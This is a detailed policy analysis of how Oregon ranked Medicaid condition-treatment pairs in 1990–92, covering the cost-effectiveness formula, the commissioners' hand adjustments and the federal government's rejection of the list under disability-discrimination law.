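The computer's ranking of roughly 1,600 condition-treatment pairs contained some startling neighbours. Dental caps for teeth with exposed pulp came out nearly as high as surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo implants outside the womb and can kill the mother. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991), a hostile commentary, lists several more:

- Treatment for thumb-sucking and for acute headaches ranked much higher than treatment for cystic fibrosis.
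- Care for AIDS patients was at the very bottom.
- Childhood immunisations were missing altogether.

DiPrete and Coffman describe the thumb-sucking entry as treatment for misaligned teeth caused by thumb-sucking. They still thought it belonged well below moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

Accounts differ on why the draft ranking was withdrawn. *Priority setting in health care* attributes the withdrawal to public outcry, while DiPrete and Coffman write that the ranking conflicted with the judgment of every commissioner, physician or not. Both could be true, but the second account matters more for judging the method, because it means that the people who commissioned the formula and understood how it worked also rejected its results.

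The seriousness of a condition does enter the formula, since preventing a death adds far more to net benefit than straightening teeth, but a low enough price can make up for a small benefit. One operation for ectopic pregnancy cost as much as capping 105 teeth, so a similar rank meant that 105 repaired teeth counted for about as much as one woman saved. DiPrete and Coffman are therefore not quite right to explain the ranking by saying that such a calculation can measure what it costs to remedy a condition but "cannot address the importance of treating the condition in the first place".

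The American Prospect's writer thought better arithmetic could not help. The writer argued that no common scale exists for comparing relief from suffering with the partial return of a physical ability. The writer also argued that people want a health system to look after the sick even if they will never improve, pointing out that Medicaid spent more on nursing homes than on any other service. This second objection applies directly to the formula, which counts no net benefit when a patient's condition would be the same with or without care. That may also help explain where AIDS care ranked, since many AIDS patients in 1990 could expect to die within five years despite treatment.

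### Rescue or bad data?

In 1991, two articles offered competing explanations. In *Setting health care priorities in Oregon*, David Hadorn, whose system for classifying health services the Commission had considered using, argued that ranking by cost-effectiveness conflicts irreconcilably with the "rule of rescue". *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* recounts that the ethicist Albert Jonsen introduced this term in 1986 after watching officials assess medical technology. These officials would accept efficiency as a reason to refuse treatments that improve life, but not treatments that save it. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes a passage in which Jonsen compares artificial hearts to the rope thrown to the drowning, and mobile critical care units to the rush into a burning building. Jonsen was uneasy about the impulse to rescue, calling it "more instinctive than rational".

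If Hadorn was right, no improvement in Oregon's data would have made the list acceptable, because people would still insist that surgery for ectopic pregnancy rank far above dental caps, regardless of cost.

Eddy asked in the title of his article whether cost-effectiveness analysis had failed, and answered that Oregon had not given it a fair trial. Baker's notes separate Eddy's technical complaints, about overly broad categories and mistakes in outcomes and durations, from his conceptual ones. According to a letter published in reply, *Cost Containment in Oregon*, Eddy also blamed errors in the cost data and vague descriptions of health.

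He also defended some of the strange results. He argued that critics who laughed at the dental caps were comparing one tooth with one operation and ignoring the price. He also argued that a surprising rank doesn't prove an error, because the purpose of an analysis is to tell people something they don't already know.

Both men thought the urge to rescue mattered, but they disagreed over whether a number could represent it. Eddy accepted that the formula left out what he called vicarious utility, the satisfaction people get, to some degree, from knowing that others will be rescued. He proposed asking the public how much this was worth and including the answer in the calculation of benefit.

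A modest bonus of 35 per cent on each QALY from an appendectomy would lower its cost per QALY from $122 to about $90, the same as ear surgery. But no finite bonus is large enough if people would refuse to let any amount of dental work outweigh a life.

No single explanation covers all the anomalies. The rule of rescue cannot account for the missing immunisations, which were an omission. It also fits a list of services imperfectly. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* reports the objection that the rule is a psychological trait which makes people favour a patient they can identify over others in equal need. The seven-year-old whose transplant Oregon would not fund was such a patient, but a list entry such as "surgery for ectopic pregnancy" does not identify a patient. People seem to have objected to the draft because they held a more general belief that mortal danger comes first.

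However, bad data could explain the ranking of dental caps only if the figures for caps were wrong. Caps are cheap and effective, so a formula with perfect data could still have ranked them near a life-saving operation.

### Testing the two explanations

Tammy Tengs and her colleagues later checked whether the draft had actually ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness* (1996), they compared the order of Oregon's lists with the orders implied by the state's own data and by estimates from published economic studies. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is +1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

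| List | Match with Oregon's own data | Match with published estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 draft | +0.99 | −0.08 |
| 1991 | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| 1992 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| 1993 | −0.03 | +0.24 |

The draft followed the state's cost-effectiveness figures almost perfectly, with a correlation of +0.99, so the ranking was not miscalculated. But those figures had essentially no relation to what economists had found elsewhere (a correlation of −0.08), which is good evidence for Eddy's view. The commissioners built the 1991 list from broad categories and their own judgment. Although it no longer ranked treatments by cost per QALY, it came closer to the published estimates than the draft did.

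A mismatch does not by itself show that Oregon's numbers were wrong. Economists had studied only some treatments, and their methods varied. Most importantly, Tengs and colleagues compared one set of cost-effectiveness figures with another, so their result does not show whether Oregonians would have accepted a ranking based on accurate figures.

In an experiment that bears on that question, Ubel and colleagues (1996, *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices*) asked economics students to rate three states of health, using a simple scale or one of two standard methods of trading health against time or risk. They then gave each student rationing choices, with the numbers set from that student's own ratings so that the student should have found the two options equally good. If a student rated a condition at 0.9, for example, curing it would be worth 0.1 of a life, so curing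 100 people should be as good as saving 10 from fatal appendicitis.

The students' choices implied that treating severely ill people was worth 10 to 100,000 times more than their ratings had suggested. All three rating methods gave too little weight to saving lives. This supports Hadorn, because the students supplied their own values, and their ratings and choices still conflicted without the involvement of Oregon's clinicians or its accounts.

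It also casts doubt on Eddy's remedy. The students' rationing choices contradicted one another. A treatment worth ten times as much as another according to one answer might be worth a hundred times as much according to a different answer. Ubel and colleagues concluded that direct questions about rationing could not replace the usual ratings until the answers became more consistent. The study had only 42 students, according to Voorhoeve's *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (2020), but it gives reason to doubt that a telephone survey of a thousand people could reliably measure the vicarious utility of an appendectomy.

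Voorhoeve, a philosopher, reanalysed the answers to see which students would refuse to trade at all. Two of the conditions were a cyst on a tendon in the hand, which is visible and occasionally causes mild pain, and a benign brain tumour that causes constant and often severe headaches. He infers that 36 per cent of the students thought no number of cured cysts could equal the benefit of saving ten people from appendicitis, but gave a number of cured tumours that could. About 60 per cent gave a number for both conditions, and 5 per cent for neither.

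Other surveys that he reviews show a similar division between small and large harms:

- In an online survey of 532 people, mostly with an interest in philosophy, 95 per cent said that no number of headaches should come before one young person's life. Only 32 per cent said the same of paraplegia.
- More than half of 83 Spanish students would save ten newborns before treating a very large number of people, such as 100,000, for moderate pain or discomfort. Yet the median student would treat 225 people with a severe condition instead of saving the ten newborns.
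- Among 827 members of the general public, 40 per cent would cure ten people of quadriplegia before any number, out of a million, with a paralysed foot. When the alternative was paraplegia, only 7 per cent refused to trade.

None of these samples is ideal, since the philosophers chose to answer and respondents may value a newborn's life differently from an adult's. But the results suggest that "irreconcilable" is too strong. Many people will weigh a life against other benefits if each benefit is large for the person who receives it, but they reject adding up tiny benefits to outweigh a life.

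A rule can reflect that distinction. In 2006, a Dutch advisory council proposed that public funds should not pay to treat any condition that takes away less than 0.1 of a year's health per year. Above that threshold, the state would pay more for each year of health gained when the condition was more severe. Voorhoeve defends the general form of this proposal, though not the exact threshold.

Adopting the Dutch threshold would not have fixed Oregon's draft, though, because its survey weights were too large. Headaches or dizziness had a weight of 0.305, and being overweight or having acne had 0.215, more than twice the cut-off. Among the symptoms with a weight above zero, only wearing glasses, at 0.055, would have counted as minor. Changing the formula would have helped little unless Oregon also found a better way to measure how bad each symptom is.

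### When a formula and a judgment disagree

The commissioners were right to test their formula by looking at particular results. A score that puts dental caps beside emergency surgery suggests that something may be wrong, but doesn't show what. The draft's odd results had several causes. Someone had left out immunisations. The high rank of dental caps reflected a real disagreement about whether small benefits add up. Other results might have been correct, and seemed wrong only because the commissioners forgot that the money for one operation would help a hundred people.

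To tell these cases apart, the Commission would have had to trace each surprising rank back through the cost, duration, probabilities and weights. Instead, it abandoned the whole formula and kept the net-benefit scores for a smaller role. This is understandable, since it was trying to rank nearly all of medicine in under two years, but it never found out how much of the draft could have been kept after correcting the calculation.

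Eddy's warning about surprises applies here. If officials keep a formula's results when they match expectations and overrule them when they don't, the formula adds little except an appearance of calculation. Errors also get through, because nobody investigates a result that looks sensible. For example, a net benefit of 0.241 for ear surgery looks reasonable, but the table lists 15 per cent of the untreated patients as dead. OTA's reviewers checked every twentieth pair on the list, 35 in all, whether or not anyone had complained about it, and so discovered that most of the scores they checked were hard to defend.

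## How was the 1991 list made, and how much of it came from the public?

After withdrawing the draft, the commissioners stopped comparing every treatment on one scale. They sorted treatments into 17 categories of care, ranked the categories, and used the net-benefit scores only to order the treatments within each category. Then they reviewed the list line by line and moved treatments that seemed misplaced. They sent the list to the legislature in May 1991. A year later, the OTA audit in Terdal's filing compared the published order with the one the categories and scores alone would have produced.

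### Ranking the categories

The commissioners used a version of the Delphi method, in which members of a group give their opinions separately, see how these compare with everyone else's, and then revise them. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person at risk of needing it, and its necessity to a basic package of care. Each then received a report comparing their scores with the group's. The commissioners met to discuss their reasoning and could change their scores afterwards. At a final meeting, they reordered some categories by collective judgment.

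| Category | Kind of care | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acute and fatal; treatment prevents death with full recovery | 64 | Appendectomy |
| 2 | Maternity and most newborn care | 48 | Obstetric care |
| 3 | Acute and fatal; treatment prevents death without full recovery | 61 | Therapy for bacterial meningitis |
| 4 | Preventive care for children | 4 | Immunisations |
| 5 | Chronic and fatal; treatment improves length and quality of life | 182 | Therapy for asthma |
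| 6 | Reproductive services, except maternity and infertility | 4 | Contraception |
| 7 | Comfort care for the dying | 1 | Hospice care |
| 8 | Preventive dental care | 1 | Cleaning and fluoride |
| 9 | Preventive care of proven value for adults | 1 | Mammograms |
| 10 | Acute, not fatal; patient returns to previous health | 60 | Therapy for vaginitis |
| 11 | Chronic, not fatal; a single treatment improves quality of life | 106 | Hip replacement |
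| 12 | Acute, not fatal; patient does not return to previous health | 28 | Keyhole repair of the knee |
| 13 | Chronic, not fatal; repeated treatment improves quality of life | 81 | Therapy for chronic sinusitis |
| 14 | Heals by itself; treatment speeds recovery | 31 | Therapy for diaper rash |
| 15 | Infertility services | 4 | In-vitro fertilisation |
| 16 | Less effective preventive care for adults | 1 | Diabetes screening |
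| 17 | Treatment brings little or no improvement | 32 | Therapy for viral warts |

The commissioners called categories 1 to 9 "essential", 10 to 13 "very important" and 14 to 17 "valuable to certain individuals".

This order answered the main complaints about the draft. A low price could no longer put a minor treatment alongside a life-saving one, because every pair in category 1 started ahead of every pair in category 11. Childhood immunisations, which the draft had left out, now ranked high. Medical therapy for HIV was at line 158, but treatment in the last six months of life was near the bottom, at line 702.

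Ranking by category also created a new problem. In *The Oregon Plan*, Haas and Hall point out that it implies giving heart surgery to everyone eligible before paying for a single hip replacement. They thought the useful question was what mix of the two would do the most good, since the benefit of heart surgery depends on the patient's age, risks and extent of disease. Some patients gain so little from it that a hip replacement for someone else may be worth more.

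### From categories to a numbered list

Eight of the categories describe a type of service, such as maternity care. For the other nine, the commissioners labelled each condition acute or chronic and then applied fixed thresholds to the clinicians' estimates. They classed a condition as fatal if at least 1 per cent of untreated patients died. They classed treatment as bringing full recovery if at least 90 per cent of the survivors had no symptoms, or if the average quality of life after treatment was at least 0.9.

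Under these thresholds, a small error in an estimate could move an illness hundreds of lines. If clinicians put the untreated death rate for a curable acute illness at 1 per cent, it belonged among the first 64 lines, but at 0.9 per cent it belonged in category 10, which began at line 367.

The commissioners reviewed the placements and changed some. OTA's clinicians checked a sample of 35 and thought two were wrong and six debatable. They also found some of the boundaries between categories medically meaningless. If treatment works equally well for a vaginal infection and chronic cystitis, the fact that only the first is acute is a poor reason to rank one higher. Categories 11 and 13 differ only in whether the treatment needs repeating. The Commission preferred single treatments because they were likely to cost less and be more convenient for patients.

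Within each category, pairs were ranked by net benefit, from highest to lowest. The commissioners then reviewed the list line by line. Each physician on the Commission reviewed about 200 pairs and recommended changes to their positions, which the whole group considered. The commissioners relied on professional judgment, their understanding of community values, the ratio of cost to benefit, and sometimes cost alone.

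They defined basic health care as "a floor beneath which no person should fall" and advised the legislature to fund all the essential services and most of the very important ones. The line at 587 came close to that, covering 358 of the 366 essential pairs, 224 of the 275 very important ones and 5 of the remaining 68.

If the commissioners had not moved any pairs, the legislature would have funded all 560 pairs in categories 1 to 12 and the first 27 of the 81 pairs in category 13. Net benefit would have decided coverage only within category 13, because category alone would have decided it for every other pair. This helps explain why OTA could correct the survey's contradictory answers without moving any treatment across the funding line.

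### What determined a treatment's rank

The Commission's staff thought the line-by-line review had moved about a quarter of the pairs. OTA was able to compare the computed and published positions of 660 pairs and found that only 11 were the same. Of these pairs, 53 per cent had moved at least 25 lines and 24 per cent at least 100.

Some of this movement was accidental, because raising one pair pushes down every pair it passes. But pairs the commissioners hadn't deliberately moved should have stayed in the same order, and OTA found virtually no blocks of pairs that had stayed together. It concluded that the commissioners had probably moved more than a quarter of the pairs deliberately.

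A condition-treatment pair's category had a correlation of 0.85 with its final rank, while its net benefit had a correlation of only 0.47. Squaring these correlations shows that category alone accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation in rank and net benefit alone for about 22 per cent. These shares overlap because the same clinical estimates helped determine both. The computed ranking, which used category and net benefit together, had a correlation of 0.87 with the published list, so net benefit was almost no help in predicting a pair's final rank once its category was known.

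The categories did more than the commissioners' hand adjustments to reduce the influence of the net benefit scores on the list. Net benefit had a correlation of 0.41 with the list before the commissioners adjusted it and 0.47 afterwards. Their changes scrambled the order within most categories but brought the list as a whole slightly closer to the scores.

Price affected the rankings inconsistently. Of the 25 pairs that cost $100,000 or more, 15 fell by at least 100 lines in the review, while 62 per cent of those under $1,000 rose. But nearly half of the pairs costing $40,000 or more finished in the top 300 lines, and a third of the cheapest went unfunded.

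Sixty pairs changed sides of the funding line, 30 in each direction. If the line had been at 500, 102 pairs would have changed sides.

### Following particular treatments

The table compares the computed and published positions of four treatments. The computed position for comfort care follows from the 363 pairs in the six categories above it.

| Condition and treatment | Category | Computed line | Published line |
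|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatorenal syndrome: medical therapy | 3 | 166 | 606 |
| Alcoholic cirrhosis: liver transplant | 5 | 263 | 690 |
| Acute conjunctivitis: medical therapy | 14 | 656 | 358 |
| Imminent death: comfort care | 7 | 364 | Between 100 and 199 |

The commissioners made good use of hand adjustment in the case of hepatorenal syndrome, which is kidney failure caused by severe liver disease. The condition started in category 3, for treatments that prevent death, although many clinicians regarded it as untreatable. The commissioners moved it down 440 lines to line 606, below the coverage cutoff. OTA's reviewers thought even that was too high for a treatment that generally doesn't work.

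The fall of liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis is much harder to defend. They finished 324 lines below transplants for liver failure with other causes, which were at line 366, well inside the funded part of the list. According to the minutes of the House Committee on Human Resources (1991), commissioner Rick Wolpat told legislators that the Commission had ranked transplants as 15 separate treatments, based on their effectiveness and how far they reduced later costs and needs. But OTA found that the two kinds of liver transplant had similar success rates, so effectiveness cannot explain the gap.

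Cost might explain why the transplant fell, since several other expensive transplants fell too, but the operation presumably costs about the same whatever destroyed the liver. The transplant may also have fallen because of the view, expressed at the community meetings, that illnesses linked to lifestyle deserve low priority. However, the Commission's 1991 report named personal responsibility among the factors it might consider, or consider more fully, in future lists. A patient who was refused the transplant could not have learned from the list whether the reason was cost, a medical judgment or the patient's drinking.

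Conjunctivitis, by contrast, gained coverage, as did lice and scabies, which rose from line 662 to line 434. These conditions can spread from person to person, so the commissioners may have been considering the public's wish to favour treatments that also protect others. OTA, however, thought these pairs had probably been in the wrong category from the start.

### How much came from the public

The telephone survey was the only part of the public consultation that entered the calculation as numbers. Those numbers were used to calculate net benefit, which had the weaker influence on rank. Everything else residents said affected the list through how eleven commissioners understood thirteen general values.

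Accounts differ on how the commissioners used those values. Bodenheimer writes that they ranked the categories according to the thirteen values, while OTA describes the three scores for society, the individual and necessity. Both may be right if commissioners kept the values in mind while scoring. In that case, nobody can say how much weight each value received, or whether two commissioners understood "quality of life" the same way.

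OTA judged that the category order seemed to reflect what the public had said. Life-saving treatment, care for mothers and children, prevention and dental care ranked high, and treatments that achieve little ranked low. Commissioner Ellen Lowe told the House Committee on Human Resources that the public had named dental care as a high priority, and preventive dental care became an "essential" service.

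Comfort care is the best evidence that the public's values had an effect. The formula had scored it at zero, despite the support for it at the community meetings. Putting it in category 7 would have placed it at line 364, but the commissioners raised it by at least 165 lines. Preventive dental care and proven preventive care for adults, which would have come next at lines 365 and 366, rose about as far. By adjusting these rankings by hand, the commissioners served values that the calculation had missed or ranked lower.

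The 1991 list left out mental health care, even though it was among the services that witnesses at the hearings had asked for most often. A subcommittee ranked 51 mental health and addiction services separately, for inclusion in 1993. Cost-effectiveness also had little influence on the published list, although it had come third among the thirteen values. Representative Jackie Taylor, who had taken part in the process locally, told the commissioners that people there had been more concerned about the "bang for the buck".

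A general resemblance between the list and the thirteen values is weak evidence of public influence. A panel of doctors would probably also have put appendectomy and maternity care near the top and warts near the bottom without holding public meetings. Public influence would show most clearly where informed people disagree, for example about a transplant for a heavy drinker, but the record is least helpful in those cases.

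### Correcting the data or replacing the public?

One defense of the hand adjustments is that the calculated scores were unreliable. OTA's reviewers could not justify most of the scores they checked, so following the calculation strictly would have preserved its mistakes. Looking back in 1997, Bodenheimer thought many details were open to criticism but found in the list "a large dose of common sense".

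He also reports that when the Commission later ranked the treatments by an entirely different method, 85 per cent of them ended up in almost the same position. The two lists may agree largely because the commissioners corrected both, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* reports that they adjusted about 75 per cent of the lines by hand on the later list, which took effect in 1994.

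The review also missed some of the errors it was supposed to catch. For disorders of the points where tendons attach to bone, the 1991 list funded surgery at line 493 but not medical therapy at line 642. Doctors normally try medical therapy first and operate only if it fails, so the list encouraged the more expensive and invasive treatment.

The less favourable reading is that the commissioners used their own discretion and officials credited the result to science and the public. *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb*, a post on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, describes the list as meant to be "an objective and scientific vehicle" for setting priorities. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the commissioners made their final changes to the list "as clinicians and as representatives of those to be covered". Several were clinicians, but it is harder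 to see how they represented the people to be covered, since the governor had appointed them and few of those people had come to the meetings.

OTA thought that another group following the same steps would be unlikely to reproduce the exact ranking. It did not consider this a reason to reject the list in Oregon, but warned that the list would lose whatever meaning it had if other states adopted it. OTA's assessment seems right, and it limits how precisely anyone can attribute a rank to the public. Residents' values plausibly shaped the broad order of the categories, but they cannot explain why a treatment ranked at line 580 rather than line 595, the kind of difference that decided whether Medicaid would pay for it.

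The commissioners' discretion would have been easier to accept if they had explained how they used it. According to HHS's letter in Terdal's filing, their report named community values, including quality of life and ability to function, as a basis for the adjustments. But these general grounds covered hundreds of moves and didn't explain any particular one. OTA had to look for patterns in treatment cost and patient age, and the staff's low estimate suggests that nobody had kept a count of the moves.

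Even a one-sentence reason for each move would have made a large difference. If the entry for hepatorenal syndrome had read "treatment rarely works", the staff could have corrected the clinical estimate itself, which would have improved every later ranking. If the entry for alcoholic cirrhosis had given cost as the reason, anyone could have asked why the same cost was acceptable at line 366. If it had given drinking as the reason, Oregonians could have argued about that openly, and a patient would have known what to contest. Residents could also have counted how often the commissioners cited each of the thirteen values.

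A record might also have helped commissioners turn repeated judgments into rules. When the Commission rebuilt the list in 2006, it found that multiplying each pair's score by a weight for its category adjusted the score appropriately in most cases. Much of what commissioners had been doing by hand apparently followed a pattern they could have written down.

### Patients who share a line

The commissioners ranked each condition-treatment pair for its average patient, but many pairs were too broad to have a meaningful average. Explaining every decision to move a pair on the list would not have solved this problem.

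Line 640, which the legislature did not fund, combined several disorders of the testicles and other glands. One of them, overactive testicles, may need no treatment. Another, Schmidt's syndrome, in which the adrenal glands fail, is fatal if untreated, but the treatment is cheap and completely effective. Line 663, also unfunded, combined a simple sore throat with gangrene of the tonsils. Each line's low rank was reasonable for some patients but potentially disastrous for others.

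These were extreme examples of a common problem. In OTA's sample of 35 pairs, 10 covered such varied conditions that published research could not yield a reliable estimate of the outcome. In 14, the outcome depended heavily on the patient's other illnesses or characteristics. Half of the sample had at least one of these faults. Age often predicts how well a treatment will work, but the Commission separated children from adults for only two conditions because it feared that more distinctions by age would look discriminatory.

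Narrower pairs would have helped up to a point. But one research group had listed as many as 2,000 reasons for performing a hysterectomy, and OTA estimated that dividing all of medicine properly could produce tens of thousands of lines. The commissioners could not have debated that many lines, an actuary could hardly have priced them, and doctors would have struggled to use them.

At the House hearing, Representative John Meek predicted challenges to health care workers' decisions under the list. Wolpat replied that the final decisions would be administrative ones for the state's Medicaid office, and that the Commission did not intend to write guidelines for medical practice. The Commission later did write guidelines. DiPrete and Coffman explain that some apply where a single diagnosis code covers both mild and severe illness, as with psoriasis.

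## Why did the federal government reject the list as disability discrimination?

Oregon applied for its waiver in August 1991. On 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, wrote to Governor Barbara Roberts that he could not approve the plan until Oregon had resolved several legal problems, most of them under the ADA. He praised much of the plan and urged the state to apply again. Because other states might copy Oregon, he thought it "critically important" that the plan comply strictly with the ADA.

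Sullivan enclosed a legal analysis (reproduced in Terdal's filing) in which HHS objected to the telephone survey, two of the values from the community meetings, and the ranks of two treatments.

### What the law allowed

The ADA forbids states from denying qualified people the benefits of public services because of a disability. President George H. W. Bush signed it in July 1990, and most of it took effect eight days before Sullivan's letter. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act had applied a similar rule to federally funded programmes since 1973. Both laws define a disability as an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. Such impairments can include cancer, heart disease, HIV infection and alcoholism, as well as blindness or paralysis.

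In *Health Care Rationing and Disability Rights*, the law professor Peters (1995) explains that laws against racial discrimination presume race is irrelevant, whereas disability discrimination laws let officials consider a disability if it affects whether someone meets a programme's essential requirements, even after reasonable adjustments. A state therefore need not pay for an operation that a patient's illness makes useless. It is harder to say whether the state may give a treatment low priority because the patients it saves will be disabled.

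The Supreme Court had allowed states some room to cut Medicaid. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), it let Tennessee cut coverage from 20 hospital days to 14. *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA* (Roggin, 1994) reports that 27.4 per cent of disabled hospital patients needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8 per cent of other patients. The Court upheld the limit because the limit applied to everyone and left disabled patients with access to care.

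HHS cited this case when it told Oregon that a state could lawfully consider factors such as the cost of a procedure, the length of a hospital stay and the prevention of death. Oregon could also use any "content neutral factor that does not take disability into account". HHS therefore accepted that Oregon could ration care, but objected to how it did so.

### The survey and the 0.5 test

HHS thought the telephone survey had turned "stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities" into numbers. It cited research showing that people without a disability systematically underrate the lives of people who have one. OTA and the Commission had both found this pattern in Oregon's survey, and the Commission's report noted it for five problems, including trouble breathing and trouble thinking clearly.

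According to HHS, Oregon's lawyers did not dispute the bias or its influence on the ranking. They argued that the influence was small. OTA had also concluded that the survey weights had relatively little effect on the final order.

HHS replied by citing a calculation from Oregon's own statistical analysis, although Roggin attributes the calculation to HHS. It showed that replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places in the ranking, more than 50 services at least 50 places, and one service 161 places.

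This shows that the survey mattered, but equalizing the values is a poor way to measure bias. It removes any prejudice against wheelchair users, but also the difference between wearing glasses and having extensive burns. The law professor Alexander Capron objected that nobody, disabled or not, regards all outcomes as equally good.

The value of 0.5 isn't neutral for disabled people either. With the weights from the public survey, a patient who survives but needs a walker or wheelchair has a quality value of 0.627, and the substitution lowers it to 0.5. It also lowers the value for a patient with any other single problem, except being confined to bed or to a wheelchair that someone else controls, which was the only problem whose weight took away more than half of perfect health.

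OTA ran a better test by reranking the list with the answers of people who had experienced each problem. This moved only six condition-treatment pairs across the funding line, so Oregon's lawyers were right that the bias had a limited effect on the list as a whole. But three of the six treatments would have gained coverage, which would have made a considerable difference to a patient who needed one of them.

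HHS also set a stricter standard than the lawyers were trying to meet. It wanted evidence that forbidden factors "had no effect on the list". Oregon could hardly provide this while any part of the calculation used the survey, and HHS told the state to rank the treatments again without it.

### Two values from the community meetings

HHS also told Oregon to stop using "quality of life" and "ability to function". The commissioners had taken these values from the community meetings and used them to rank categories and adjust the list. Participants had connected both with independence and emotional well-being. HHS reasoned that giving priority to restored health and independence expressly places a higher value on people without disabilities.

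Some of HHS's evidence for this was weak. HHS complained that the commissioners had moved treatments for "severe or exacerbated conditions" down the list, and called that phrase "almost the very definition of a disability". But the sentence in the Commission's report, which Roggin quotes, is about prevention. Where treatment for a severe condition ranked above preventing the disease or disability, the commissioners reversed the order, which they could do without valuing a disabled person's life any less.

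The objection to counting function also goes too far if it applies to all of medicine. A hip replacement is valuable mainly because the patient can walk again with less pain. If function counts for nothing, there is little reason to rank the operation above a treatment that does not work, and many of the patients who would lose out are disabled. Capron accepted that the ADA might forbid a rule that expressly denied care to a group because of its disability, but he thought it absurd to read the Act as stopping a state from spending limited money on other conditions first.

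HHS had a much better case where quality of life helps to decide which lives to save.

### Saving a life that will include a disability

Suppose two diseases kill everyone who goes untreated. Treatment A saves 60 patients in 100 and restores them to perfect health. Treatment B saves 95 in 100, but the survivors need a walker or wheelchair. They have no other health problems.

| Treatment | Survivors per 100 patients | Quality value of each survivor's life | Net benefit |
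|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 0.60 × 1 = 0.600 |
| B | 95 | 0.627 | 0.95 × 0.627 = 0.596 |

Oregon's formula ranks A just above B, although B saves 35 more people out of every 100. If A also saved 95 out of every 100, it would score 0.950 and B would still score 0.596, only because B's survivors would have a disability.

Using different raters would reduce the penalty for disability but not remove it. People who had used a walker or wheelchair gave needing one a weight of 0.238, which raises B's score to 0.95 × 0.762 = 0.724. B would then beat A, but it would still lose to a treatment that saved only 73 people in 100 and left them in perfect health.

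The order of the Commission's categories had a similar effect, since it put life-saving treatments that bring full recovery above those that do not. This order alone would not have taken coverage from anyone in 1991, because both categories were far above the funding line before the commissioners moved individual treatments. The list also did not score individual patients, so a wheelchair user with appendicitis had the same claim to an appendectomy as anyone else. HHS's charge that Oregon valued disabled lives less is therefore more accurate about the formula than about the coverage that most disabled people would have received.

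Peters proposes a narrower limit than HHS did. He concludes that courts would probably find it unlawful to use quality of life to rank life-sustaining care, but that a state may use survival or success rates in proper circumstances. These rates can still disadvantage patients with some disabilities. For example, diabetes makes some heart treatments less likely to work, and patients with lung disease are poor candidates for coronary bypass surgery. Peters thinks the arguments against using such rates are "surprisingly powerful", but not strong enough to rule out their use.

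Under his limit, treatment B would rank above treatment A because it saves more people, and a hip replacement could still get credit for restoring function. The limit seems to fit what is wrong with the formula better than a ban on considering function at all. Oregon would still have to decide how many hip replacements are worth one life, which the draft ranking had failed to resolve.

Peters thinks quality of life is relevant even for life-saving care, and calls for a debate about when the law should allow its use there.

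### Livers and premature babies

HHS objected to the ranking of liver transplants without relying on an argument about quality of life. Oregon would not pay for a transplant for alcoholic cirrhosis (line 690) but would for other kinds of cirrhosis (line 366). HHS found no medical reason for the difference, such as a lower success rate, and concluded that Oregon had denied coverage solely because of the patient's alcoholism. The ADA forbids denying a treatment because of a disability if patients in the same situation without the disability would receive it.

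HHS's most convincing objection was to Oregon's refusal to cover liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis. OTA had found similar success rates for patients with and without alcoholic cirrhosis, and Peters points out that Oregon's refusal applied even to people who had stopped drinking. HHS suggested following Medicare, which covered these transplants if the patient had enough social support to help with rehabilitation. Under that rule, coverage depended on whether the new liver was likely to last, regardless of why the old one had failed.

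The case of the premature babies is harder to judge. Oregon ranked care for low-birth-weight babies of at least 500 grams at line 22, and would cover it. It ranked life support for babies under 500 grams and born before 23 weeks of pregnancy at line 708 of 709. The state defended this low ranking by saying that only one in ten of these smaller babies survived and that the survivors were likely to be disabled.

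The first reason concerns the chance of preventing death, which HHS allowed a state to consider. The 1991 list applied a similar cut-off to terminally ill cancer patients, and HHS's analysis did not mention that line. The second reason is the kind of judgment HHS had just forbidden. Because Oregon gave both reasons, nobody could tell whether the low chance of survival would have been enough by itself. HHS did not discuss the survival rate. It wrote only that the distinction between the babies raised "similar concerns" to the one between the transplant patients.

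HHS also objected under the Child Abuse Amendments of 1984, which set standards for withholding treatment from medically fragile infants and leave much to the judgment of the treating doctor. HHS thought a blanket refusal of life support was inconsistent with the amendments.

### Whose ratings should count?

People who have lived with a condition often rate it as less bad than other people expect, perhaps because they know more about it. Someone who has never used a wheelchair may imagine only what they would lose, while a wheelchair user also knows what the rest of daily life is like. On this view, Oregon should have relied on ratings from people who had lived with the conditions.

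But people may also adjust to a limitation by expecting less from life, so a mild rating does not prove that the limitation does little harm. An argument for asking everyone is that the public pays for Medicaid and anybody might one day need the treatments it covers.

Relying on experienced raters would have helped disabled patients in only some ways. The raters' weights raise the value of saving someone who will go on living with a condition, but lower the value of curing it. A disabled person could reasonably want the state to give high priority to both. Oregon's formula could not fully do this because it used one number for both purposes.

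Allhoff (2005), in *The Oregon Plan and QALYs*, argues that the choice of raters matters less than it seems. If healthy people rate an outcome at 0.6 and patients rate it at 0.8, the healthy people's bias affects every treatment in the same way, so it does not change the order of the list, which alone decides what the state covers.

The survey results give this argument some support. According to *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, the weights from people with and without experience of a problem correlated at 0.96, so the two groups largely agreed on which problems were worse. But the bias varied by problem. Experience reduced the weight for using one's own walker or wheelchair by 0.147, but the weight for being confined to bed or a wheelchair controlled by someone else by only 0.060. The 40 people who had needed help with eating or going to the bathroom rated needing that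 help as worse than other people did, although with so few people the difference may be due to chance.

Even a uniform bias could change the ranking. Suppose healthy people give a condition a weight of 0.4, patients give it 0.2, and every other condition shows the same two-to-one difference. Switching to patients' weights lowers the value of curing the condition from 0.4 to 0.2, but raises the value of saving the life of someone who will still have it from 0.6 to 0.8. A treatment that saves 70 people in 100 and restores them to perfect health scores 0.7 with either set of weights. The switch therefore moves this treatment from above to below saving the person who keeps the condition.

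### Law or election-year politics?

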